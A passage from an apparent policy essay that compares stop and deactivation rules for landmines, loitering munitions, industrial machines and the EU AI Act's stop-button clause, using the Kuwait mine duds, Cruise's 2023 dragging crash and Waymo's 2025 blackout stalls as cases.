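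- Self-destruction: an automatic mechanism, inside the munition or attached to it, destroys the munition.
- Self-neutralisation: an automatic mechanism inside the munition makes it inoperable but does not destroy it.
- Self-deactivation: the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly.

The CCW's December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons uses the same three terms, though it joins them to timely deactivation with "and/or".

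A self-destruction mechanism has to detonate the mine at the right moment, so a broken wire can leave the mine live. Self-deactivation only requires the battery to go flat, which batteries do reliably. This makes it a good backup, although it works slowly and leaves the explosive in the ground.

Amended Protocol II requires anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance to have both self-destruction and self-deactivation features. The designer must ensure that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must have a self-deactivation feature so that no more than one in 1,000 still functions as a mine after 120 days.

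Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines. Up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days, but no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself late, the backup may fail in only 10 of them, or 1%:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

If the first mechanism failed in only 1% of mines, the backup could fail in 10% of those mines and the army would still meet the limit.

The calculation depends on how often the backup fails in mines whose first mechanism has already failed. A manufacturer can't show that the design complies by testing the backup on its own and finding that it fails in 1% of all mines. In a batch of 10,000, that is 100 mines. If a hard landing damages both mechanisms at once, all 100 could be among the 1,000 that failed to self-destruct, and the army would leave ten times as many working mines as the Protocol allows. The manufacturer has to test the two mechanisms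 together, under the conditions that might break both.

Amended Protocol II allows an army to lay by hand anti-personnel mines that lack these mechanisms inside a marked and fenced area, provided that soldiers monitor the area, keep civilians out and clear the mines before leaving, or hand the area to another state's forces that accept these duties. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside such an area must meet the same figures as scattered ones. The Protocol sets no figures for scattered anti-vehicle mines, and requires them to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible".

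States could also postpone complying with the figures for older mines until as late as December 2007, nine years after the Protocol entered into force. Belarus made a declaration to this effect in March 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. During the postponement, a scattered anti-personnel mine still had to meet one of the two requirements.

### Duds in Kuwait

The best field evidence on these mechanisms comes from the 1991 Gulf War, before the Protocol set its limits. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) compares the Pentagon's reliability claims with what a clearance company found in Kuwait. American forces reported using about 118,000 scattered mines, which they could set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines' batteries were supposed to run out within 120 days.

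The mines were designed to err towards destroying themselves early. Each mine tested its own circuits before arming, and the roughly 0.5% that failed destroyed themselves at once. The others were meant to self-destruct after 80 to 100% of the set time, so a four-hour mine could go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes. Soldiers who needed the mines for the full four hours lost some protection, but people who later crossed the ground were less likely to meet a live mine.

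The Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked in 99.99% of mines, which would have left about 12 duds. The company Conventional Munitions Systems reported 1,977 duds in just one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors. Those duds were about 1.7% of all the mines American forces reported using, nearly 170 times the claimed failure rate.

In its reply to GAO, the Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. The company had reported 746 duds of one artillery-delivered anti-tank mine, although American forces had fired only 432 of that type. This is a serious error in the data, unless the forces' records were wrong. But excluding all 746 still leaves 1,231 duds, about 100 times as many as the department's rate predicts. GAO adds that the department supplied no alternative count, and that the department's project manager for mines had visited the operation and thought the company's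 records thorough and accurate.

The Army's 1998 field manual also departed from the 99.99% figure, warning soldiers that 2 to 5% of scattered mines fail to self-destruct. At that rate, 118,000 mines would leave between about 2,400 and 5,900 duds. Disposal experts waited 22 days before approaching duds of one common type, about one and a half times the longest timer setting.

The Pentagon's tests may still have been honest. Over 14 years, its testers set out almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground and found no live ones afterwards. But according to the Army's field manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, which is common in Kuwait, and on vegetation, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces. Other tests gave worse results even away from the battlefield. An Army study in 2000 found dud rates of more than 7% and more than 10% in two versions of the anti-tank mine. Human Rights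 Watch cites court documents showing that 40% of the anti-personnel mines in another American system were hazardous duds.

The Kuwaiti failure rate of 1.7% is well below the treaty limit of 10%, though it compares less well with the Pentagon's claim. But if each of the other six sectors had contained as many duds, the rate would have been nearly 12%, and GAO had no counts for those sectors or for Iraq. The number of duds also doesn't show whether the mines would have met the 120-day limit, because a mine that failed to self-destruct may later have run out of battery and stopped working.

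A mine with a flat battery can still be dangerous. The company's disposal teams treated the duds as hazardous. Some staff told GAO that, more than a year after the war, they had seen what they believed were dud mines explode with no apparent trigger. They suspected that the desert heat had set them off. The 120-day limit covers only whether a device will "function as a mine", so a device could meet the limit and still kill someone who picks it up.

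Despite these uncertainties, GAO could check the Pentagon's claim because it included figures. If the Pentagon had said only that its mines became harmless "in a timely manner", a count of 1,977 duds would have been much weaker evidence against that claim.

### Calling off a loitering munition

A loitering munition, a circling aircraft with a built-in warhead, differs from a mine in that its operator can often still send it commands after launch. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 types. Manufacturers or others describe most as having an "abort/wave-off" capability, which lets the operator call off a strike if, for example, a civilian enters the area.

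The Israeli Harop, for example, flies by itself to a holding area and circles there. The operator then directs it to the target area over a two-way radio link, watches its video and selects a target, which the Harop tracks and dives on. The manufacturer says the operator can abort the attack and use the same Harop to attack again.

Some descriptions of a wave-off cover less than that. Bode and Watts describe it as a way to respond to changes between detecting a possible target and authorising a strike. An operator with only that ability can decline to attack but may not be able to break off a dive. Civilians may appear after the operator has authorised the strike, so a rule requiring "an abort capability" would have to specify which ability is required.

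Even a munition that can break off a dive has a point of no return, as Finland told the expert group in Geneva. That point depends on the munition's speed, the delay in the radio link and how sharply the munition can turn. Bode and Watts warn that public information often doesn't include exact technical capabilities, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose a munition starts its dive 1,000 metres from the target at 100 metres a second, so it will hit in 10 seconds. The abort command takes half a second to arrive, and the munition needs another 2.5 seconds to pull out, so the operator must send the command at least 3 seconds before impact. If she needs 4 seconds to recognise a refugee on the screen and decide to abort, the refugee must appear at least 7 seconds before impact. The abort command can therefore protect only people who come into view before the dive or in its first 3 seconds.

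A slower dive would give her more time, but it would also give the enemy more time to shoot the munition down. She would have less time if she were supervising several munitions. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If she is watching another screen for the first 3 seconds of the dive, she will be too late to wave the munition off.

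The Harpy, an older Israeli munition built to destroy air-defence radars, can abort without an operator. It can fly for nine hours and search an area for radar signals that match those in its program. When it finds one, it can attack the radar without direct supervision. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can abort the strike and go back to circling.

This automatic abort prevents a wasted attack but does not protect civilians. The Harpy has no camera, so it would not break off if a school bus stopped beside a radar that was still transmitting. IISS's *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (2021) defines a lethal autonomous weapon partly by its ability to abort an engagement for reasons such as civilian casualties. The Harpy's response to a lost radar signal falls well short of that ability.

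### When the radio link fails

Before launch, the designer has to decide what a munition does if it loses contact with its operator. It can continue the attack, return, crash or self-destruct. It can also circle until the link comes back, but if its fuel runs out first, one of the other outcomes will follow.

A loitering munition is usually safest returning if it has not yet selected a target, has enough fuel and was built for recovery. Some types can return if they have not attacked anything, but others, such as the Israeli Delilah, cannot be recovered and self-destruct when the mission is aborted. Both self-destruction and a crash endanger people below.

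The hardest choice is what a munition should do if it loses its link after the operator has selected a target. If it breaks off, an enemy can defeat every attack by jamming the link, but if it continues, the operator can no longer call it off. The American Switchblade can keep tracking a moving target that its operator has selected, without further directions. This reduces the operator's work and the munition's need for the link, but the tracking feature alone does not establish whether the munition is designed to continue an attack when the link is lost.

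Aviram (2025) explains in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)* that camera-guided munitions generally need an operator, and therefore a data link, until they lock on to the target. He expects the link to become optional once manufacturers have cheap and reliable software that recognises targets automatically. Some other munitions already have no radio and fly to coordinates set before launch, so nobody can call them off. Ground-based communication reaches only about 200 kilometres, while some loitering munitions can fly 2,500.

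The war in Ukraine has shown how vulnerable radio links are. Aviram cites a study by RUSI, a British defence institute, which found that Russian electronic warfare units brought down about 90% of Ukrainian drones in March and April 2022. They had the most success jamming satellite navigation and the drones' data links. Ukraine has also used jamming extensively against Russian loitering munitions. It claims to have neutralised more than 70 to 80% of them, though it also used anti-aircraft guns and has a reason to report high figures.

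Jamming gives manufacturers a strong incentive to build munitions that can finish an attack alone. The idea is older than the 2022 invasion, and Aviram doesn't claim that the war caused the shift to automatic target recognition. In 2020 the head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said greater autonomy would minimise the effect of electronic countermeasures on its munitions. Bode and Watts report that by January 2023 company officials were saying the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". Bode and Watts also cite suggestions that the war could prompt the necessary software changes.

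Automatic target recognition can let a munition attack after jamming has cut off its operator's ability to stop it. Suppose an army launches 100 camera-guided munitions, and the enemy jams the links to 60 of them before they have locked on. If the munitions need an operator to select the target, those 60 cannot attack. The other 40 can, and their operators can still stop them. If the manufacturer adds automatic target recognition, all 100 can attack, but nobody can stop the 60 with jammed links.

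Before the upgrade, jamming also protected any civilians whom those 60 munitions might have hit by mistake. Nobody had designed it as a safeguard, and a munition that crashed could still hurt someone, but a munition that lost its link could not select a target on its own.

The Hague Convention's one-hour rule suggests a compromise between continuing the attack and breaking it off, because the hour starts when the user loses control. After losing the link, a munition could have a short period to finish attacking the target its operator had selected. It could not select another, and when the period ended it would have to return or make itself harmless. This would limit the unsupervised attack to a place and time that the operator had some chance to assess.

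The length of that period would matter a great deal. In the earlier example, 10 seconds would be enough to complete a dive, but in 10 minutes the munition could follow a lorry from an empty road into a market, where the operator might not have approved the attack.

### If no command arrives in a civilian system

The EU's stop-button clause does not specify what a high-risk AI system must do if no command arrives. If the overseer is ill or the connection to the control panel fails, the system can keep running and still comply with the clause. The fail-safe plans mentioned in Article 15 could include an automatic stop, but the Act sets no time limit for them.

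A provider could borrow the idea of a time limit from the mine treaties without waiting for a new law. The bank's recruitment filter rejected 4,000 applicants between Monday and Thursday. If its permission to reject people had lapsed every evening unless a recruiter renewed it, and nobody had renewed it on Monday, it would have stopped after about 1,000 rejections. A time limit helps much less when the overseer is present but inattentive. If a recruiter had renewed the permission every evening without looking at the results, the filter would still have rejected 4,000 people by Thursday.

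The rule on anchored mines adds a trigger that doesn't depend on the overseer. A broken cable shows that the mine is no longer in the conditions its user intended. For the filter, a comparable sign might be a sudden jump in the rejection rate for one age group. The program could then pause itself and pass the applications to a recruiter. This check would catch only faults the provider had thought to measure, so the bank would still need someone to review individual cases.

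The torpedo rule is the most useful for actions already under way, because it applies to the weapon after launch and requires nothing of the ship that fired it. The bank could likewise delay the effect of each rejection letter for seven days, keep the vacancy open until then, and withdraw any mistaken rejections. An applicant rejected by mistake would still have a bad week, but would not lose the job.

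Amended Protocol II also addresses a problem like the one the bank had with its mail server. Some mines have an anti-handling device that sets them off when someone tampers with them. The Protocol bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device is designed so that it can still work after the mine has stopped working. An equivalent rule would require the provider to identify which connected parts could continue the harm after the filter halts, and to make sure they stop too.

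The stop-button clause also sets no permitted failure rate. A standard could set one, such as at most one failure in 1,000 trials of an automatic pause. The Kuwaiti duds are a reason to run those trials with real workloads and ordinary network faults, since a pause that never fails in the laboratory may fail on a bank's overloaded server.

An automatic stop is much easier to justify for a mine than for many civilian systems, because a deactivated mine endangers nobody except perhaps the soldiers relying on it. But if the insulin pump in the Spanish guide lost its permission to operate at midnight because a doctor had not replied, the patient could be in danger by morning. The pump's provider would have to choose another default, such as a fixed dose the doctor had approved beforehand, and specify how long it could safely run on that dose.

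## Emergency stops on industrial machines

European law has required emergency stops on industrial machines for decades, and its rules are much more detailed than the stop-button clause. The current rules are in the Machinery Directive of 2006. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. Like the AI Act, the Regulation excludes military equipment.

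Both machinery laws describe what a stop must achieve but set no general stopping time. Manufacturers use technical standards and measurements to show that a particular machine meets the requirement.

### What an emergency stop must do

Under section 1.2.4 of the Regulation's Annex III, every machine needs an ordinary control that brings it safely to a complete stop. This control must override the start controls, and the machine must then cut the energy supply to the parts that drive it. Most machines also need an emergency stop, which must:

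- stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks"
- trigger protective movements where necessary, such as separating two rollers that have caught a worker's sleeve
- keep the stop command in force until someone deliberately releases it
- work in every operating mode

The 2006 Directive has the same requirements in almost the same words. The first three also appear in NIST's *A Guide to the EU Machinery Directive*, which covers a still earlier version of the law, so they have remained in the law through two revisions.

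The first requirement is that the machine stop quickly and that the stop not cause a new accident, and these two demands can conflict. If a crane carrying a steel beam stops dead, the beam may swing into somebody, so the crane has to slow down over a second or two. The manufacturer must find the fastest stop that is still safe. The stop-button clause includes only the demand for safety, in the words "safe state".

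The rule covers the whole emergency stop device, which a description on the European Commission's website defines as the control together with the components that stop the hazardous functions, so a good button connected to a worn brake doesn't comply. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

Under the machinery rules, releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. A factory saw that started turning when somebody released the stop button would break these rules. By contrast, in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, making a Patriot launcher ready also fired it.

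### Machines that don't need one

The Regulation exempts hand-held and hand-guided machines. It also exempts any machine on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures the danger requires. The 2006 Directive has the same exemptions, and so does *Safety of machinery* (2006), an edition of the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, ISO 13850.

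Suppose a small grinder's wheel coasts for 20 seconds after the operator switches it off. A second, red switch that only cut the same current would not stop the wheel any sooner, and it might do harm if workers trusted it to stop the wheel at once. If the red switch also applied a brake that stopped the wheel in two seconds, it would lessen the risk and the exemption would not apply.

Norway's workplace rules take a similar approach. *Section 10-10. Emergency stop*, from the labour inspectorate Arbeidstilsynet, bases the need for an emergency stop on the risks and on how long the equipment normally takes to stop.

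An inspector can check the grinder's exemption with a stopwatch, which is impossible with the AI Act's "as appropriate and proportionate".

An exempt manufacturer still has to deal with the hazard. The Regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards through design where possible, then to add protective measures such as guards, and finally to warn users about any remaining risks. Emergency stops are "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", so a manufacturer can't rely on a worker to press a button before a blade reaches his fingers. Designers must also limit the need for operators to intervene and avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which was the Patriot crews' task.

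### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's drives. It is the safer choice for a slow, level conveyor carrying heavy boxes, because friction halts the belt almost immediately and the stop doesn't depend on working electronics.

A category 1 stop uses the machine's power to bring it to rest under control, then cuts the power. This suits an industrial centrifuge, whose drum might coast for several minutes if the operator cut the power immediately, but might stop in 20 seconds if the motor braked it. Braking requires the motor's electronics to still work, so a designer might add a timer that cuts the power after 25 seconds even if the drum is still spinning.

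A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on. It is useful for a robot arm that holds a car door while a worker fits a hinge, because cutting the power might let the arm sag before its brakes engage. The Regulation calls this an operational stop and requires the machine to monitor and maintain the stopped state.

ISO 13850 allows only category 0 and 1 stops for emergencies. In a category 2 stop, the robot arm still has power, and only its control system, which may be the part that has failed, keeps it from moving.

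An emergency stop can leave some of a machine's power on. *Emergency stop halts a hazardous movement*, by the German safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, distinguishes it from an emergency switching-off device, which removes all power. If a scrapyard crane is lifting a car with an electromagnet, for example, cutting all the power would drop the car. Under the Regulation, a machine must not drop what it is holding when its power fails, and some circuits may stay live to hold parts.

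Article 14 of the AI Act does not distinguish between categories of stop. A paused recruitment program that can still send emails resembles a robot arm in a category 2 stop, because a software fault could restart either.

### Measuring the stopping time

Many machines stop without anyone pressing a button. A light curtain, for instance, is a row of light beams that stops a machine when a person breaks one of them. It has to stand far enough away that the machine comes to rest before the person reaches it. The standard for this distance is ISO 13855, whose third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), appeared in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new formula:

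S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the distance in millimetres. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand or arm. T is the total time the machine takes to stop after the person breaks the beam. D_DS allows for how far somebody can reach past the safeguard, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes.

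For a person walking towards a machine that stops in half a second, K × T is 1,600 mm per second × 0.5 seconds, or 800 mm. If the two supplements total 900 mm, the light curtain must stand at least 1,700 mm from the danger. If the brakes later wear until the machine needs 0.7 seconds to stop, the distance grows to 2,020 mm, and the factory must move the curtain back by 320 mm or repair the brakes.

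A designer can also calculate the required stopping time from the available space. If a wall leaves room for only 1,500 mm, the supplements take up 900 mm and the person covers the remaining 600 mm in 0.375 seconds. The machine must stop within that time, or the designer must choose another safeguard, such as a fence.

The manufacturer must calculate or measure T. If the manufacturer measures it, the standard requires the highest of ten results. If nine tests gave between 0.42 and 0.46 seconds and one gave 0.50, using the average would put the curtain too close for the slowest stop, which is the one most likely to injure somebody.

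Under the standard, the required distance for a moving machine also includes how far it travels before it stops. Suppose a transport robot drives towards a worker at 1,000 mm per second, its safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and it then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. It covers 100 mm while reacting and 200 mm while braking, so the required distance is 800 + 300 = 1,100 mm, plus the supplements.

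The 2010 edition had a single supplement, C. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor manufacturer Leuze explains that its replacement, D_DS, allows for people reaching over, through or under the beams. The revision also drew on workplace accidents. The gap between beams may now be no more than 400 mm, to stop people climbing through, which in practice rules out light grids with only two beams. Erdorf advised companies to apply the new edition at once, although in August 2025 following it did not yet give manufacturers a presumption of compliance with the law. Leuze has an interest in that advice because it sells grids with more beams.

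The light curtain automates two parts of intervention time, noticing and deciding, so a manufacturer can give one figure for the whole sequence. The formula in ISO 13855 uses a fixed walking speed for the person but has no allowance for an overseer's reaction time, because no overseer takes part.

### Machines that drive themselves or learn

The Machinery Regulation adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless transport robot in a factory. Depending on the risk assessment, the robot must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while a remote supervisor is giving it orders.

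Where relevant, such a machine must also have a supervisory function that sends the supervisor information, including alerts about dangerous situations, and lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is inactive. The Regulation defines the function as "non permanent surveillance", so the supervisor need not watch all the time and relies largely on alerts to notice faults.

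One badly drafted sentence in these rules allows the supervisor to stop, start or move the machine only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera. This restriction is sensible for starting the machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails. The best interpretation is probably that the supervisory function is no longer active once the camera fails, so the machine has to stop anyway.

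The emergency-stop section doesn't apply to a mobile machine's driving, which has separate braking rules. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if they detect a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. This makes loss of control a reason to stop, as the Hague Convention's one-hour rule does, but here the manufacturer chooses the time limit.

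Under the Regulation, machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which change how they act through machine learning, must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in ways that could create a hazard, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. For example, a robot arm may learn a faster way to stack crates, but not one that carries them outside its fenced area.

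### How the 2026 amendments separated the two laws

Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of a robot with an AI safety component could have had to meet both the machinery rules on emergency stops and Article 14 of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act, including the stop-button clause, no longer applies directly to AI systems that are high-risk because they are machines or parts of machines.

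The European Commission must instead add requirements for these systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must provide a consistent level of protection and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

Manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that wanted the change, welcomed it in *AI omnibus* (2026) and put the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the decision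 concerning because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to perform.

Workers probably lose little protection on emergency stops, since the machinery rules are stricter than the stop-button clause they replace. The risk is that workers lose other protections in Article 14, such as the duties on automation bias and on understanding a system's limits, which have no full equivalent in the Machinery Regulation. Whether those duties are kept in a useful form depends on what the Commission writes. If it merely copied the stop-button clause into the Regulation, including the words "as appropriate and proportionate", manufacturers might argue that the stricter stop rules no longer fully apply to AI.

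### Can a general law set stopping times?

A defender of the stop-button clause could reply that a law covering both recruitment software and robots cannot set stopping times and has to leave them to standards. This is right about the times. Even the Machinery Regulation, which covers only machinery and related products, sets no single stopping time for saws and centrifuges. ISO divides its machinery standards into basic ones for all machines, generic ones for a particular hazard or safeguard, and specific ones for particular types of machine. Standards bodies could do the same for AI, with a general standard on stopping and separate ones for recruitment or medical devices.

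But the reply doesn't explain why the clause omits the parts of the machinery rule that don't require numbers. A legislator could have required high-risk AI systems to stop as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and to stay stopped until a person deliberately restarts them. The rule on related equipment would have settled whether the bank's mail server must stop along with its recruitment filter, at least if the two were designed to work together.

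Relying on standards also works badly when they are late, and the Omnibus cites their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Without a finished standard, a machine manufacturer still knows that the stop must be as fast as safety allows, while the provider of a recruitment filter has only the words "safe state" as guidance. The Omnibus has also weakened the reply, because most robots no longer fall directly under the clause. But the remaining systems still range from recruitment software to gas networks, so a single number is no more practical than before.

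A better objection is that AI has no equivalent of walking speed. People cross a factory at about the same speed everywhere, but a wrong rejection may do lasting harm in two days at one bank and in three weeks at another. A standard for AI therefore couldn't copy the machinery formula, but it could copy the method of measuring how long a stop takes and designing the rest of the system around that time. Suppose the provider plants ten faults in the recruitment filter, and recruiters take up to three days to notice each one and stop the program. The bank would then hold each rejection letter for three days plus a margin, just as a factory places a light curtain farther from a machine that brakes slowly.

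The margin would have to be large because the time a recruiter takes to notice a fault can vary widely. A recruiter who finds nine faults within three days may never notice the tenth, whereas a brake's stopping time varies so little that ten tests are enough.

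## Automated cars and the choice of a safe state

Driverless cars are a good test of the phrase "halt in a safe state" because they can stop within seconds, but the place where they stop may be dangerous. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after a collision but then wrongly moved again. In 2025, taxis in the same city operated by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, stayed stopped in the road when they should have moved.

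The stop-button clause would not have applied directly to these cars even in Europe. Type-approved vehicles are in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where the 2026 Omnibus also placed machinery, so carmakers follow the vehicle rules. The comparison is therefore about how the rules are drafted.

### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9.29 p.m. a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two into a single timeline that starts at the moment the Cruise car hit her.

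| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Cruise's remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds make the software order a stop |
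| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on, with her underneath |

The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. The car then moved because its software had classified the impact as being on the car's side. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The programmed response to this supposed side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

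The car was already in the outermost lane. But the software's map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the car's position and looked for a better one.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The software no longer identified the pedestrian as a person, but this made no difference because the collision response treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The designers had therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting what might be a person, but only if the impact was on the side. To decide whether to move, the software had to locate the impact correctly when the sensors could barely detect what the car had hit.

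The car eventually stopped because her body resisted its movement. A wheel spun, the wheel speeds no longer matched, and the software switched to a "degraded state" in which the car had to stop. The car never detected that somebody was underneath. Koopman writes that it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet if it had not stopped then.

Cruise's cars had five degraded states, ranked by how well the car could still drive. A car with a fairly serious malfunction would pull over to the side of the road, and one that had lost its main driving system would stop in its lane. This is a reasonable way to deal with broken cars, and it resembles the stop categories for industrial machines. But the ranking was based only on the condition of the car, and on 2 October the car was in perfect working order and should have stayed where it was.

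Cruise paid for both investigations, and Koopman advises readers to assume that they present the company as favorably as possible. The account of the dragging is still probably accurate, because it is so damaging to Cruise.

### Why the car pulled over

Pulling over after a collision is often right. If two cars scrape each other on a busy road, leaving them in the traffic lane risks a second crash. Koopman suggests that Cruise's designers may also have been responding to public criticism of earlier incidents in which its cars stopped and blocked the road. He recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote staff.

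A human overseer could not have prevented the first impact. The pedestrian landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, and Exponent puts a typical driver's response time at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even when the hazard is expected. The dragging would have been much easier to prevent, because the car could have waited to move again until a person had looked. The remote staff connected within five seconds, while the car was still pulling over. According to Cruise's later notes, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps.

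They might not have made the right decision. The first video they received was three seconds long and showed only the collision, and Cruise initially classed the accident as minor. But if the car had needed their approval to move, it would have stayed still while they hesitated, instead of moving before they could object, as it did under supervised operation.

The emergency-stop rule for machines would have had the same effect, since it requires a stopped machine to stay stopped until somebody deliberately releases it. But a car stopped in traffic may need to move sooner than a factory saw, so carmakers can't simply adopt that rule for every stop.

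### What the recall changed

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 copies of its collision-detection software. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the accident of 2 October. The company did not explain how the new software would distinguish a frontal impact from a side impact, or whether it would wait for remote staff. Cars would still normally pull over after many other collisions.

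Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven more than five million miles by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. The accident therefore makes the lower rate less plausible, though a single accident can't establish the true rate.

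NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, described the danger more broadly than Cruise did, saying that any additional movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. That would have been a better starting point for the design, because any movement after a crash would then have to be justified. Cruise's update corrected the response to one kind of collision, but the car might still have responded wrongly to another unusual one.

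### The Waymo stoppages of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee before it goes. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the answers came late.

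For a fleet, intervention time includes the wait for a free employee, which is longest when a problem affects many cars at once. Suppose 20 remote employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, and can together answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary evening with 10 requests a minute, almost every car gets an answer straight away. If 200 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits five minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has for each car, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning authority.

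*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with a state regulator, has the best figures on the stoppages. Waymo had disclosed that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on. That leaves up to 64 cars that somebody had to fetch, close to SFCTA's count of at least 63. SFCTA also writes that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, but it probably counted stoppages as cars.

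The stoppages outside the 96% success rate did real harm. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. A stoppage also delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that its staff were too busy to record every incident.

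The surge only partly explains the hotline's problems. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

Waymo suspended its service at 5.55 p.m., told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. The city received most of its reports about the cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Some of those reports may have concerned cars that had been stuck for a while, and evening traffic would have made any obstruction worse. Still, suspending the service was not enough to clear the streets, because a car that can't find its way out of a jam stays stuck even after it stops taking passengers.

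Many of the cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. This was fairly safe for each car individually, but several stopped cars can together block a street, and some of the Waymo cars were blocking other Waymo cars. According to a commentary published by Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator's software and staff treat every car as independent.

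Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means asking for confirmation less often. Cruise's update was instead meant to keep a car still. Both changes make sense as responses to the accidents that prompted them. But Waymo's could let more mistakes through if remote employees used to catch them when they checked, and the company's account doesn't include how often they did.

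Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More remote staff would shorten the queue for help, but they can't help a car that has no connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. An earthquake could do so across a much larger area. Each car therefore needs a way to clear the road without remote help.

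### Minimal risk conditions and the ten-second request

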